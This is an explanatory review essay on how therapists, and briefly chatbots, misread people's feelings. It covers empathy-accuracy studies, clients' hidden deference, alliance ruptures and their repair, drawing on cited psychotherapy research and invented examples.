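# When therapists and chatbots misread people's feelings: the harms of wrong emotional interpretation

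## How one person reads another's feelings, and how the reading fails

An emotional interpretation is a statement about what another person feels, or why, that goes beyond what that person has said. Friends and relatives often make such statements, and therapists make them as part of their work. More recently, machines have started making them too. Wearable sensors label the wearer's mood, and chatbots, which run on AI systems called language models, sometimes comfort people who never said they were upset. A misattunement is a mismatch between the feeling in the statement and the one the person has. Many misattunements cause no harm because the person says "no, not really" and the conversation moves on. Harm is more likely when the person doesn't object or becomes unsure of what they feel.

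Psychotherapy is a good place to start because therapists name feelings deliberately and have debated for decades how far to go in doing so, and because researchers have asked both therapists and clients afterwards what the client felt.

### Reflection, interpretation and the educated guess

Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who put empathy at the centre of therapy in the 1940s and 1950s, described it as sensing the client's private world as if it were one's own, without ever losing the "as if". *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science* (Nook and Zaki, 2026) divides empathy into sharing another person's feeling, working out what that feeling is, and wanting to help. These usually occur together, but one can occur without the others. A therapist can share a client's anxiety and still be wrong about what the client is anxious about, or about which of them was anxious first.

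A standard way for therapists to show understanding is reflection, which means restating what the client has said or implied. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simple reflections, which add little or nothing to the client's words, from complex ones, which guess at a meaning the client has left implicit. By the paper's definition, even a complex reflection stays within what the client could presumably notice for herself. An interpretation offers her something new, such as a motive she has not recognised or a link between her present mood and her childhood.

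Researchers who classify therapists' remarks disagree about where reflection ends and interpretation begins. One well-known scheme scores certain deeper remarks as interpretations, while another scores the same remarks as reflections. A complex reflection of a feeling is already an emotional interpretation. Whether a remark does harm probably depends less on its label than on how far it goes beyond anything the client has said.

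*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of a therapist inferring a feeling that is close to what the client said. The client complains about a visitor who has turned up night after night to use the computer, once at around midnight, and says that life feels chaotic. The therapist guesses that this leaves the client feeling invaded. The client never used that word, but it follows closely from the complaint.

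Dialectical behavior therapy includes this kind of guess among its six levels of validation, which are ways for a therapist to convey that a client's responses make sense. Marsha Linehan, an American psychologist, set out the levels and developed the treatment for people at high risk of suicide. At level one the therapist listens attentively, and at level two she accurately reflects what the client has said. At level three she voices a feeling or thought that the client has not stated. At level four she explains the client's reaction by his history, and at level five by his present circumstances. At level six she treats him as an equal, without professional distance. Teaching material from Palo Alto University describes level three as "mind reading what the client is not saying", and tells clinicians to phrase the guess as a question and be willing to be wrong. The 2011 paper by Elliott and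 colleagues warns therapists not to assume that they are mind readers.

Therapists risk guessing at what a client feels because a paraphrase is little proof of understanding. Anyone with a decent memory can repeat back that a client is anxious all the time. An accurate guess shows that the therapist has understood something the client had not yet put into words. The 2011 paper describes Mark, a 30-year-old waiter trying to become an actor, who tells his therapist that he is in a panic, worries he is completely falling apart, and has never experienced anything like this before. She answers that it is as if he doesn't even know himself any more. "Yes! That's it," he says, and describes feeling lost in a big cloud. As they keep talking, he becomes less agitated and more sad, and he begins to think aloud about the conflict in his life.

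The therapist's guess worked, but the exchange also shows how hard it is to check a reading from outside. Mark's next words, "I don't know myself anymore", repeat the therapist's. Most likely she had recognized something he felt. But a client who had just picked up a striking phrase from someone he trusted might have said the same thing, and nobody could tell from the transcript alone which had happened.

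### One wrong guess and four outcomes

In an invented example, a client tells her therapist that her sister did not come to their father's funeral. He says, "You're furious with her." In fact she felt relieved, because the two of them would have quarrelled and the day went quietly without her sister.

She may correct him: "No, I was glad, actually. Is that awful?" The therapist has lost a few seconds but learned something that a paraphrase might never have brought out, so his wrong guess has done about as much good as a right one. The advice to guess tentatively and accept being wrong depends on clients making such corrections.

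A client whose therapist suggests that she is angry may say "I suppose so" and keep her doubts to herself. Outwardly agreeing while privately disagreeing is called deference, and clients have described it to researchers often enough for it to have its own literature. Her therapist now believes that she is angry. When he asks about her anger the next week, she will have to decide whether to admit that she disagreed or keep pretending to agree.

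She may withdraw, talking about the caterers, giving shorter answers or perhaps canceling her next appointment. She was already half ashamed of the relief, and he has just told her what a sister ought to feel. The misreading harms the alliance, the working relationship between client and therapist. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) traces the usual definition to the psychologist Edward Bordin, who described the alliance in the 1970s as agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on its tasks, and a personal bond. Therapists call a strain or breakdown in the alliance a rupture.

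The client may instead come to believe the therapist, which is adoption. On the way home she thinks about his remark and remembers other occasions her sister skipped, and by evening she is angry. If the remark caused the anger it was meant to describe, it worked as a suggestion. Any harm could then extend beyond therapy, because she might call her sister and start the quarrel that her sister's absence had prevented.

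A therapist who misreads a client's feelings learns of his mistake only if she corrects him. "I suppose so" and "yes, I am" sound much alike, so he can hardly tell whether she is deferring to him or has come to believe his interpretation. If she withdraws, he can easily mistake that for grief.

Elliott and colleagues (2023) reprint an exchange from the sixth session of a client they call Paula, who had been talking about feelings of failure. Her therapist offered an ambitious guess about the self-criticism behind them. Paula was silent, sighed deeply, and said nothing for another 8.8 seconds. Then she said "no" and began to give her own explanation. The therapist had passed over the early signs, and the result was a small rupture. A more compliant client might have sighed without ever objecting.

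Paula's therapist and the one in the invented funeral example made different mistakes. The second therapist got the kind of feeling wrong, hearing anger when his client felt relief. If she had been mildly irritated with her sister, "furious" would have been an error of strength. If she had been furious with her father for setting his daughters against each other, the error would have been one of cause. Paula's therapist made an error of cause. She did feel that she had failed, but the therapist misjudged why. Errors of cause may be the hardest for a client to catch, because the feeling named is real, and it is easy to mistake agreeing with half of a sentence for agreeing with all of it.

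There is some reason to take errors about the strength of a feeling seriously, though they look minor by comparison. *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes*, an analysis of therapy by written message, links matching a client's negative tone with better results. It advises therapists not to express more negative emotion than the client does.

### How accurate therapists are

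Researchers usually score a therapist's reading of a client's feelings by comparing it with the client's own account. Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions*, followed 93 clients and their 62 therapists in a university setting. After each session, the clients rated the positive and negative emotions they had felt during it. The therapists rated their own emotions and estimated their clients'.

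The analysis separates two things that are usually both called "accuracy". Tracking is how closely the therapist's estimates rise and fall with the client's ratings, and direction is whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. If a client rates her sadness 2, 4 and 3 over three sessions and her therapist guesses 3, 5 and 4, he has tracked her perfectly but overestimated her sadness every time. The same statistical model also accounts for the tendency to project one's own mood onto the other person. *Love Lost in Translation*, which applies the model to couples, calls this assumed similarity.

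Therapists tracked their clients' emotions, and tracked negative ones better than positive ones, but they tended to overestimate negative feeling and underestimate positive feeling. Their own emotions also influenced their estimates. This was partly reasonable because therapists' and clients' feelings were similar, so a therapist's own mood gave some indication of the client's.

The typical therapist in this study notices when a client feels worse, but thinks she feels worse than she does. This bias may be sensible, since people bring their troubles to therapy and missing real distress is usually a more serious mistake than slightly overestimating it. But the same bias misled the therapist in the funeral example, who heard a painful feeling instead of a welcome one.

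These results may be limited evidence about misreadings that therapists say aloud. The therapists filled in a questionnaire after the session, and a therapist who privately overestimates a client's sadness may never say so. The ratings covered levels of positive and negative emotion, so they can reveal mistakes about how strong a feeling was and some mistakes about which feeling it was. They did not measure whether the therapist knew why the client felt as she did.

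A deeper problem is that the client's own report may be wrong. Many therapists would say that clients don't always know what they feel, and Rogers himself wrote of sensing meanings of which the client is "scarcely aware". If so, some of the therapists' errors might be insights that the clients had not reached yet. A therapist's mistake could also change what the client reports. If the client in the funeral example came to believe during the session that she was furious, she would report anger on the form afterwards. Her rating would then agree with her therapist's, and the study would count his mistake as an accurate reading.

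### What the link between empathy and outcome leaves open

Clients with more empathic therapists tend to do better. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and outcome (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). Differences in empathy therefore go along with roughly 8% of the variation in how clients fare (0.28 squared), which is respectable for psychotherapy research. Across 295 studies, Flückiger and colleagues found almost the same correlation, 0.278, between outcome and the therapist-client alliance.

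It is tempting to turn this around and say that if empathy helps, misreading must hurt. The data don't support that step, mainly because of what the studies measured. Most of them asked clients, observers or therapists how empathic the therapist was. Few checked whether the therapist was right. In the 2011 version of the analysis, Elliott and colleagues compared the measures:

| Measure of empathy | Mean correlation with outcome | Number of effects |
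|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer's rating | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's own rating | 0.20 | 11 |
| Accuracy (therapist's estimate against client's self-report) | 0.08 | 5 |

The figure for accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in the larger 2018 analysis accuracy again predicted outcome less well than the ratings did. Clients who feel understood tend to improve more, but the evidence that being understood correctly is linked to improvement is much weaker. Five effects are very few, though, and the accuracy measures typically had therapists fill in a personality scale or symptom list as they thought the client would, which is very different from naming a feeling during a conversation. A near-zero result on such a test doesn't show that misreading is harmless.

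The direction of cause is also uncertain. A client who is improving for other reasons may well credit her therapist with understanding her. Some clients are easier to understand because they are less unwell or talk more openly, and they might have recovered with almost any therapist. The 2018 paper itself, in a passage quoted by the website Mad in America, acknowledges that empathy may depend as much on the client as on the therapist. Empathy is also hard to tell apart from warmth. One early review of more than 20 studies found that ratings of a therapist's empathy correlated 0.62 with those of genuineness and 0.53 with those of positive regard, so a client who likes her therapist may rate him higher on everything.

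An experiment could settle much of this, but it would be unethical to randomly assign distressed people to therapists who misunderstand them. The average may also hide cases in which empathy hinders treatment. Nook and Zaki cite studies in which therapists who reported more empathy did a worse job of delivering exposure therapy, which asks clients to face what they fear.

Elliott and colleagues (2023) pooled 43 samples, with 2,710 clients, and found virtually no relation between therapists' use of reflections and any measure of success, either in the client's next response or at the end of treatment. Complex reflections did no better or worse than simple ones. The studies counted reflections but didn't measure their accuracy, so the effects of accurate and inaccurate ones may have cancelled out. The reviewers suspect something similar, noting that a more speculative reflection gives the therapist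 more chances to be wrong.

The closest thing to evidence of harm comes from Atzil-Slonim and colleagues, who found that clients reported more symptoms at the next session when their therapists had misjudged their positive emotions. Therapists tracked these emotions less well. The order of events is consistent with misreading causing harm, but a client who is getting worse may be both harder to read one week and more unwell the next, regardless of what the therapist guessed.

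## Therapy clients who disagreed and did not say so

To find out how often clients don't correct a wrong guess about their feelings, a researcher has to ask them what they were thinking, preferably while they still remember.

Rennie's *Clients' Accounts of Resistance in Counselling* (1994) used tape-assisted recall, a technique Norman Kagan pioneered for training counsellors. The counsellor records an ordinary session. Straight afterwards, the client plays the recording back with an interviewer and describes what she remembers experiencing from moment to moment, including thoughts she kept to herself. The recording matters because people tend to remember an hour's conversation in general terms. A client who would otherwise say the session went fine may, on hearing one remark again, recall that it annoyed her. Rennie analysed the interview transcripts using grounded theory, drawing his categories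 from what the clients told him instead of deciding on them beforehand.

Fourteen clients took part, two of them twice, which gave 16 interviews. The eight women and six men were mostly university students, aged from their mid-twenties to mid-forties, and had been in counselling for periods from six weeks to more than two years. Their experienced counsellors used approaches ranging from person-centred therapy to behaviourism. Ten clients described resisting the counsellor. Most objected only to a particular remark or that day's plan, and otherwise seemed to have a good alliance with the counsellor. Three objected to the counsellor's whole approach, and Rennie describes their cases in detail.

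### Jack, Audrey and Paul

Jack, a first-year undergraduate, couldn't get involved in his studies. His counsellor, who was also a professor, believed the trouble came from Jack's family, especially his relationship with his father and his sense of responsibility for a sister who had recently attempted suicide. Jack thought he was responsible for his own state and wanted to talk about himself, but he didn't tell the counsellor this. He felt inarticulate and stopped paying attention. When the conversation turned to professors, he indirectly criticised the counsellor's competence as one. The counsellor backed off and began to listen more closely. Jack got to talk about himself, but he still hadn't said that he disagreed about the cause of his problem.

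Audrey was an undergraduate in her early twenties with a difficult relationship with her mother. She sensed that her counsellor thought her too inhibited to tell her family what she needed. Audrey saw herself as a normal, creative person in a neurotic family. She wanted a few practical suggestions for dealing with her mother, but the counsellor kept returning to her feelings and had her act out a conversation as if her mother were in the other chair. Audrey thought this would go nowhere but did it anyway. She feared that asking for tips would make her seem juvenile.

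Paul had a mild depression that he never got round to mentioning. He and his counsellor talked about a traffic fine, his physics course and her bandaged finger. He made a fuss about paying the fine, though he wasn't very worked up about it, and she took his side. "I know I'm just being silly," he told the interviewer. He strongly sensed that she would agree with almost anything he said. Her sympathy about the fine was a small false alarm, and she missed his depression.

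Much of this disagreement is about how counselling should proceed, and only part of it is about what clients felt. But Jack's counsellor kept steering him towards his family because of a belief about why he was struggling, and Audrey's counsellor worked on her inhibitions for a similar reason. Both clients thought the counsellor had the cause wrong. This kind of misreading can do more damage than a badly chosen word because the counsellor builds whole sessions around it.

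### Why they kept quiet

Rennie found that all the clients in the project were strongly inclined to defer to the counsellor. Jack cited the counsellor's authority: "He's the professional so I should defer maybe." While Audrey silently criticised the counsellor, she also thought that she didn't fully understand the approach and that there might be feelings still to discover. She believed the counselling was helping and didn't want to jeopardise it.

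Paul had the most elaborate reasons for keeping quiet. He couldn't decide whether his counsellor was simply chatting or was following some subtle professional plan, "chapter two of such and such a book". Telling her he had seen through the plan would be awkward, and worse if there was no plan. He might displease her and lose their bond. He also felt it was unfair to make things difficult for someone who was helping him and getting no help in return.

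*Beyond the mask of deference* (Locati, De Carli and colleagues, 2016) lists five motives for deference from a companion paper that Rennie also published in 1994. Clients feared hurting the therapist, being too critical and seeming ungrateful. They also wanted to support the therapist's ideas and quietly accepted the therapist's limitations. Locati and colleagues describe the research as a factor analysis, a statistical technique, but this doesn't match Rennie's own description of the project. The motives are better understood as themes from a small set of interviews than as measured quantities.

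Several of these motives are about protecting the therapist, so a kind and visibly sympathetic therapist may not hear more disagreement than a stern one. *Opening Up* (Kleiven, Hjeltnes and colleagues, 2020) describes a client who was talking about her family's failure to understand her when she noticed that her therapist looked sad. She didn't want the therapist to suffer, so she began to make her story sound less serious. The therapist's look may have shown real sympathy, but it led the client to hold back some of the information the therapist needed.

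### Later recall studies and a survey

Kleiven and colleagues interviewed 11 clients in Norway about early sessions, usually the third and the seventh. Each client watched a video of the session about 90 minutes afterward and paused it wherever she noticed that a feeling was present or could have been. One client sat with her eyes closed during an exercise in attending to inner experience, but told the interviewer she had more or less been pretending to do it because unfamiliar feelings frightened her.

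Another client began her fourth session by saying that perhaps she no longer needed treatment. "So you have been feeling very well, then?" her therapist asked, and she began to answer that things were going better. Watching the video later, she stopped it at this point and explained that she had been trying to say that her mother had gone to hospital, but the words wouldn't come. The therapist's inference was reasonable but incomplete at best, and the client didn't correct it. She didn't understand what was holding her back, though as far as she could tell it wasn't politeness. Even a therapist who did everything possible to seem open to criticism might therefore have got the same answer.

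The clearest case of a client falsely agreeing with her therapist about her own mind is in *Covert therapeutic micro-processes in non-recovered eating disorders with childhood trauma* (Olofsson, Vrabel and colleagues, 2022). The researchers interviewed six former inpatients of a Norwegian hospital, all women with an eating disorder and a history of childhood trauma. One, called Helena in the paper, disagreed with her therapist about whether compulsive exercise was part of her illness. By the end of the session she was telling the therapist that when the bulimia failed, the eating disorder told her to use exercise to lose weight. When she watched the video of the session, she said, "I'm actually sitting there lying." She had wanted to please the therapist and be a good patient.

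Hiding disagreement also hurt Helena. While her therapist was adding up her weekly hours of exercise, she felt contempt for the whole discussion but played along. She then felt contempt for herself, she said, because she was "a liar for not saying anything about it". Two other women in the study attributed their caution to their past. One had been hit as a child if she protested, and a therapist's rebuke still felt like a punch in the face. The other spent her sessions working out which answer would be correct.

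Helena may have been wrong about the exercise. Olofsson and colleagues chose women who had not recovered a year after treatment, and someone who is still ill may deny a symptom that she has. The interviews took place on average 170 days after the women left hospital, which is a long time to remember a passing thought, even with a video. Helena may have half believed what she said and disowned it later. Since all six women had done badly, nobody can tell from this study whether patients who recovered had spoken up more.

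Even recall interviews held on the same day mix clients' memories of the session with second thoughts. Kleiven and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't always tell whether clients had known during the session that they were holding back, or had concluded it only when they watched the recording. Paul similarly thought he had been making light of losing his traffic case, but when he heard the tape he decided that it had upset him more than he realised. Rennie does not claim that his clients' reports match exactly what they experienced, or that his findings apply to other clients.

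Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber surveyed 547 therapy clients online and published their results in 2016. According to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, they asked about 58 topics. Most clients (93%) said they had lied to their therapist at least once, and 6% had lied about more than 20 topics. The most common lie, which 54% admitted to, was about how bad they felt. The survey also found that 72.6% had lied about the therapy itself, often to be polite or to avoid upsetting the therapist, the same motives Rennie's clients had described two decades earlier.

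According to a summary of the survey by SimplePractice, a company that sells software to therapists, 29% of clients had pretended to like their therapist's comments or suggestions. This is the most relevant figure for emotional interpretation. The same share had pretended to find therapy more effective than they did.

The 29% is the share of clients who had ever done this, not the share of a therapist's comments that meet with false approval. It also doesn't measure how often the comments were wrong, since a client can dislike a true comment or like a false one. The figure may understate deference, because a client who murmurs "mm" and changes the subject might not think of that as a lie. It could also be too high for wrong readings of feelings, since "suggestions" would include homework and breathing exercises.

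*A Qualitative Meta-Analysis Examining Clients' Experiences of Psychotherapy* (Levitt, Pomerville and Surace, 2016) describes an earlier review by Ladislav Timulak of 41 studies of significant moments in therapy. One of his main findings about the moments that went badly was how disruptive it was for clients to feel misunderstood. Locati and colleagues, drawing on work by Rhodes, Hill, Thompson and Elliott, write that treatment can stall when a therapist doesn't notice the signs of hidden disagreement. They count deference among the withdrawal ruptures, in which a client pulls back without complaint, and warn of an "illusory type of alliance" that looks cooperative but produces little improvement.

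### What a client's agreement is worth

A made-up example shows how much deference weakens a client's "yes" as evidence. Suppose a therapist makes 100 guesses about his clients' feelings, and 70 are right. His clients accept all 70 and correct 27 of the 30 wrong guesses. He hears "yes" 73 times, and 96% of the accepted guesses are right. If his clients defer more and correct only 10 of the wrong guesses, he hears "yes" 90 times, and only 78% of the accepted guesses are right. That is only slightly better than the 70% chance each guess had before the client answered, but he is probably much more confident because his clients accepted nine in ten of his guesses.

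A "no" is better evidence than a "yes", since the client has to overcome some awkwardness to say it, but it isn't conclusive either. Therapists in the psychodynamic tradition, which descends from Freud, expect clients to reject some accurate interpretations because they are painful. Rennie accepts this, saying that clients' preferred plans aren't necessarily the best ones and that counsellors may see some things about a client's difficulties better than the client does. But if a therapist treats "yes" as confirmation and "no" as resistance, he can't learn from either answer that he was wrong.

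Therapists can catch some hidden disagreement if they know how clients tend to show it. *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies that used conversation analysis, the close study of how people take turns, pause and respond in recorded talk. Some clients only acknowledged an interpretation ("yeah"), while others went on to develop it in their own words, which the reviewers regard as a deeper kind of agreement. Clients who resisted often fell silent, hedged with a word like "perhaps", or nodded emphatically while steering the story elsewhere. A therapist who knew these signs would still have missed Helena's disagreement, because she said yes and then developed the idea in her own words.

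None of this shows that clients come to believe what they pretend to accept. Jack, Paul and Helena could all tell an interviewer what they really thought, so they had deferred to their therapists without adopting the interpretations. Adoption would hardly show up in a recall interview, because a client who had come to believe a wrong interpretation would listen to the tape and report that she agreed. Recall studies can therefore reveal a great deal of hidden dissent but not how common adoption is, and researchers need experiments on suggestion to study it.

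Two episodes from these studies could reflect either insight or influence. In the first, Audrey's counsellor asked her to speak as a price tag from one of her dreams, and Audrey resolved not to let herself be turned into a price tag. Then she said "my face" by mistake. The counsellor had her repeat the sentence three times, and on the third it struck her as a meaningful discovery. She may well have been right, since the slip was spontaneous. But a sentence can also seem more significant when an authority figure asks someone to repeat it.

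The other episode, from a study in Zhang and colleagues' review, took much longer. A 20-year-old woman in cognitive therapy for anxiety and depression at first met her therapist's conclusions with long silences and indirect answers. Later she accepted them with qualifications, and towards the end she was answering "that's the way it is". Zhang and colleagues describe this as gradual acceptance of the therapist's view. The therapist may have been right and the client may have needed time to see it. She may also have grown tired of objecting, or adopted a false belief. Conversation analysis can't establish which, because it studies the emotions people display to one another rather than what they privately feel.

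### Making it easier to disagree

The usual advice is to phrase a guess tentatively. "I wonder if you were angry" should leave the client more room to disagree than "you were angry". *Being right vs. getting it right* analyses a dispute in which a patient seems to have used that room. Her therapist had said that she was warm-hearted in her relationship but couldn't live out a "lustful sexuality". She understood him to mean that she wasn't warm-hearted, and she was still annoyed about it in the next session. He suggested that they watch the recording, softening the suggestion with phrases like "I think" and "almost like to suggest". After a long pause, she refused outright.

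The therapist's hedging may not explain why the client objected. She was already objecting before he softened his tone, and he may have softened it in response. A deferential client could also find a tentative guess especially easy to accept, because agreeing with "I wonder if" commits her to little.

The therapist also has to choose whose point of view to speak from. *Doing-together with words* distinguishes between formulations, which restate what the client has said from the client's perspective, and interpretations, which present the therapist's own understanding. In the session it analyses, a woman felt helpless and vulnerable, and her therapist told her that she had a strength she was unaware of. He began with "To this I would add", which presented his opinion as an addition to her account of herself rather than a replacement for it.

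A formulation such as "So you feel betrayed" may be riskier when it is wrong than a statement such as "I'd have felt betrayed", even though it sounds humbler, because it claims to speak for the client. People generally treat themselves as the authority on their own experience, and conversation analysts call this an epistemic right, a right to know and to be believed. Zhang and colleagues report that when a formulation didn't fit, clients took it as a challenge to that right and disagreed. "I'd have felt betrayed" is only about the therapist, so the client can reject it without having to defend her own account. She has less to lose by disagreeing, but that doesn't necessarily make her more likely to speak up.

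A therapist's tone can undo careful wording. In a study by Weiste and Peräkylä that the review covers, a cognitive therapist and a psychoanalyst sometimes continued the client's intonation in a quieter voice, and the remark came across as validating. At other times they raised their pitch and volume, and the remark came across as a challenge, though the two kinds of remark might look much the same in a written transcript.

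In motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure whether to change a habit such as drinking, therapists are instead advised to understate a feeling when in doubt. The reasoning is that an angry client who is told she sounds "a bit annoyed" will happily correct it ("annoyed? I was livid") and carry on talking, whereas a mildly annoyed client who is told she sounds "livid" may deny that she was annoyed at all. Understating would also offset therapists' tendency to overestimate negative feelings.

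Understatement can also do harm, however. More than half of the clients in Blanchard and Farber's survey had lied about how bad they felt. If a deferential client plays down her despair and her therapist plays it down further, she will agree that she is "a little low", and both will have missed serious distress. Milder words can also change how a person sees her problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, counsellors in a Chinese clinic restated depressed teenagers' troubles in softer terms ("a little bad" for "very bad"), and the troubles came to seem less severe. That may be good therapy, but it is a form of persuasion, and it doesn't help a therapist find out how bad things are.

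Therapists can also ask clients what they think. Rennie recommends that counsellors actively encourage clients to express their views about the approach, because the difference in power makes it hard for clients to raise them alone. *Managing Distress Over Time in Psychotherapy* describes a client who had pushed back against an interpretation. Her therapist asked whether she felt that her arm was being twisted. She said no, and explained that she was bothered because the interpretation was so obvious that of course it was true. The therapist had guessed wrong about her feelings. But the guess was about something the therapist might have done wrong, and the client could reject it and go straight on to her real complaint. She had never thought the interpretation was false, so a therapist who heard only her irritation might have dropped a correct reading.

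Repeatedly asking about feelings is less promising. Some clients whom Kleiven and colleagues interviewed grew annoyed when therapists kept asking about inner experiences after the clients had said they didn't know. Some felt they were failing to deliver what the therapist wanted. One woman who was asked where in her body she felt something noticed a new and strange feeling, but she answered that she didn't know because she wanted to be sure of it before she shared it.

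The evidence for all these methods consists of clients' own accounts and close readings of a few recorded sessions. All 18 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed were qualitative. Such work can show that a hedge or a direct question came before a correction. To find out whether it caused the correction, researchers would need to have therapists word similar guesses differently for comparable clients, then ask the clients privately what they had thought.

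The timing of an interpretation may matter as much as its wording. All three counsellors in Rennie's case studies ended the session with an interpretation or advice. Rennie thinks this habit is common because it gives counsellors a sense of having rounded things off. Paul privately dismissed the details of his counsellor's suggestion. Audrey's counsellor offered an interpretation that took her breath away, and she left unsure whether it was true, intending to think about it. Jack's counsellor told him he would have to do the spadework himself, and Jack agreed without conviction because he wanted the session to end.

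## Breakdowns between therapist and client, and their repair

Jack agreed with his counsellor's parting advice only because he wanted to leave. In a widely used scheme, that would count as a rupture. Jeremy Safran and J. Christopher Muran, the New York psychologists who developed the scheme, use the word for anything from a faint tension that neither person has fully noticed to an open quarrel. In *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher*, Muran (2019) admits that the term is memorable but misleading.

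Safran and Muran start from Bordin's definition of the alliance, so a rupture can concern the tasks of therapy, its goals or the personal bond. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) gives an example of each. One patient wants to go over his history while his therapist wants to work on the present. Another has panic attacks and wants relief, but her therapist is after insight. A third feels patronised or misunderstood. A misread feeling usually damages the bond first, but it can also lead to disagreement about tasks and goals. For example, a therapist who wrongly decides that his client is furious with her sister will soon suggest that they work on her anger.

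Many ruptures don't involve misread feelings. A client may find the homework pointless or the progress slow. A therapist may have to tell a teenager's parents that she is harming herself, and may fully understand her fury about it. The large studies count ruptures like these together with those caused by misreading, so they are only indirect evidence about misread feelings.

### Confrontation and withdrawal

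In a confrontation rupture, the client moves against the therapist by complaining about him or about her lack of progress, rejecting what he proposes, or trying to control the session. In a withdrawal rupture, she moves away from him or sets aside some of her own views to keep the peace. Muran's list of withdrawal signs includes minimal answers, abstract talk, changes of subject and deference. In the funeral example, the client withdrew when she changed the subject to the caterers. If she had asked, "Have you listened to anything I've told you about her?", that would have been a confrontation.

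Estimates of how common ruptures are depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Studies that look for a drop in the client's ratings of the alliance between sessions find ruptures in 25% to 68% of cases. When Muran's group asked patients and therapists directly, 37% of patients and 56% of therapists reported a rupture in the first six sessions. Trained observers who code recordings find far more. In two studies, they saw signs of withdrawal in every session, and signs of confrontation in 43% of sessions in one study and 91% in the other.

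These methods may not identify the same sessions. Safran and colleagues describe a study of 151 sessions with five patients. The patients reported ruptures in 42% of the sessions and observers found them in 77%, with no significant association between the two sets of judgements. The patients may have missed the tension or been reluctant to admit it, but observers may also be treating ordinary behaviour, such as a short answer, as a sign of trouble. If every session contains a withdrawal, spotting one gives little warning. Only one of the observer measures that Muran reviews predicted how patients fared, and it measured confrontation.

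Clients' own ratings have a different weakness. Muran asks whether they measure the alliance or compliance, because in an early study of his, people whose problem was being too friendly and submissive rated the alliance higher early in therapy. If the ratings measure compliance, clients could give a high score to the illusory alliance that Locati and colleagues warn of.

A therapist can also use his own reactions as a clue. Safran and colleagues describe Liz, a 26-year-old with a history of depression and of domineering, emotionally abusive partners. She seemed receptive, but her therapist noticed that he kept asking her concrete questions to keep things running smoothly. He told her this and added that it might stop her talking about what mattered most. She replied, "I don't know. What do you think?" When he remarked that each of them was asking the other to take the lead, she answered that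 he was the doctor. She had been trying to work out what he wanted so that she wouldn't disappoint him, much as she did with boyfriends. His opening remark was about his own behaviour, so Liz didn't have to accept or reject a claim about her feelings.

### Steps in a repair

*Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World* (Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag, 2022) describes three ways to repair a rupture, all of which begin when someone acknowledges the problem. The therapist can clear up a misunderstanding or tell the client that her reaction makes sense. He can change the task or the goal, for instance by replacing a thought diary that she finds useless. Or he can explore the rupture with her to find out what she needed from him. A therapist who has misread a feeling often needs to say only a few words, such as "Relieved, then. I had that wrong." Exploration makes more sense when the client can't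 say what is bothering her or has been hiding it.

To explore a rupture, the therapist points out what has just happened and asks the client what it was like. Clients are often afraid to answer, and the two have to talk about that fear before the client can say what they need. If the client has withdrawn, the therapist tries to help them move from vague discontent to a plain statement such as "I don't find this task helpful". With a client who has attacked the therapist, the aim is to move from anger to admitting that they are hurt.

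Muran gives an example adapted from a real session. A young woman arrives excited because the singer M.I.A. raised her middle finger to millions of viewers during the Super Bowl half-time show. Her therapist hasn't heard about it. She says she should have expected this, since he doesn't care about the things that matter to her. He tries to understand, but she cuts him off. After a silence, he says he is hesitant to speak. Her manner changes, and when he asks about it, she says she is anxious about how he will react to her anger. He acknowledges that he has disappointed her. As they talk, she becomes embarrassed and admits she is afraid he will reject her for speaking so strongly. He returns to her original complaint, and she says he sometimes doesn't take her seriously enough. She ends by talking about her wish to be "an empowered woman" and her fear of it.

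He could easily have addressed only her anxiety, by reassuring her that he wasn't offended. That would have been kind, and they would probably have parted on good terms, but he might never have learned what she was angry about.

There is little evidence for these steps. Safran and Muran tested their original model on 16 sessions from eight cases, and in 2011 they and Eubanks-Carter acknowledged that no independent team had replicated it. *Testing the alliance rupture repair model on two cases* (2026) compares a successful repair with a failed one. In both cases, moments of repair were linked with the therapist's acceptance, validation and curiosity. Exploring the rupture worked well in the successful case but seemed to make matters worse in the failed one. A client who already feels misunderstood may take more questions as further misunderstanding, though two cases can't establish that.

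### When the therapist presses harder

Cognitive therapy treats depression partly by finding and testing the distorted thoughts that, according to its theory, keep a person's mood low. In *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues (1996) studied 30 depressed clients, half of whom also took an antidepressant. Raters scored the alliance between therapist and client, and the client's emotional involvement, in one session per client, chosen at random from the fourth to the seventh. They also counted how often the therapist linked one part of the client's inner life to another, as in "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed."

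Such links are central to the therapy, and an earlier, smaller study had found tentative evidence that they help. In this study, clients whose therapists made more of these links tended to be more depressed at the end of treatment on one of three outcome measures (a correlation of 0.44). On the same measure, clients with a better alliance tended to be less depressed (−0.59). Once the researchers controlled for the alliance, the association between the links and depression was no longer significant.

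To see what had gone wrong, they took the 15 sessions with the most links and read the nine in which the alliance was below average. In eight of these, the therapist kept returning to distorted thoughts while the client disputed their relevance or resisted the exercises. One woman had seen her husband driving with another woman. She was very upset and wanted to talk about her pain. The therapist tried to fit her experience into a scheme in which a situation leads to thoughts and thoughts lead to emotions, then focused on her thoughts about infidelity as the cause of her sadness and rage. She insisted that her thoughts and feelings were justified. Every time she tried to talk about what she had seen, the therapist went back to the scheme, and responded to her objections by arguing for it again.

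In two of the sessions, the therapists did discuss the strain, but attributed it to the client's distorted thinking, such as an unreasonable lack of trust. They were following the treatment manual's instructions to respond to opposition by challenging the client's distorted views of the therapy. The clients became less responsive or more opposed.

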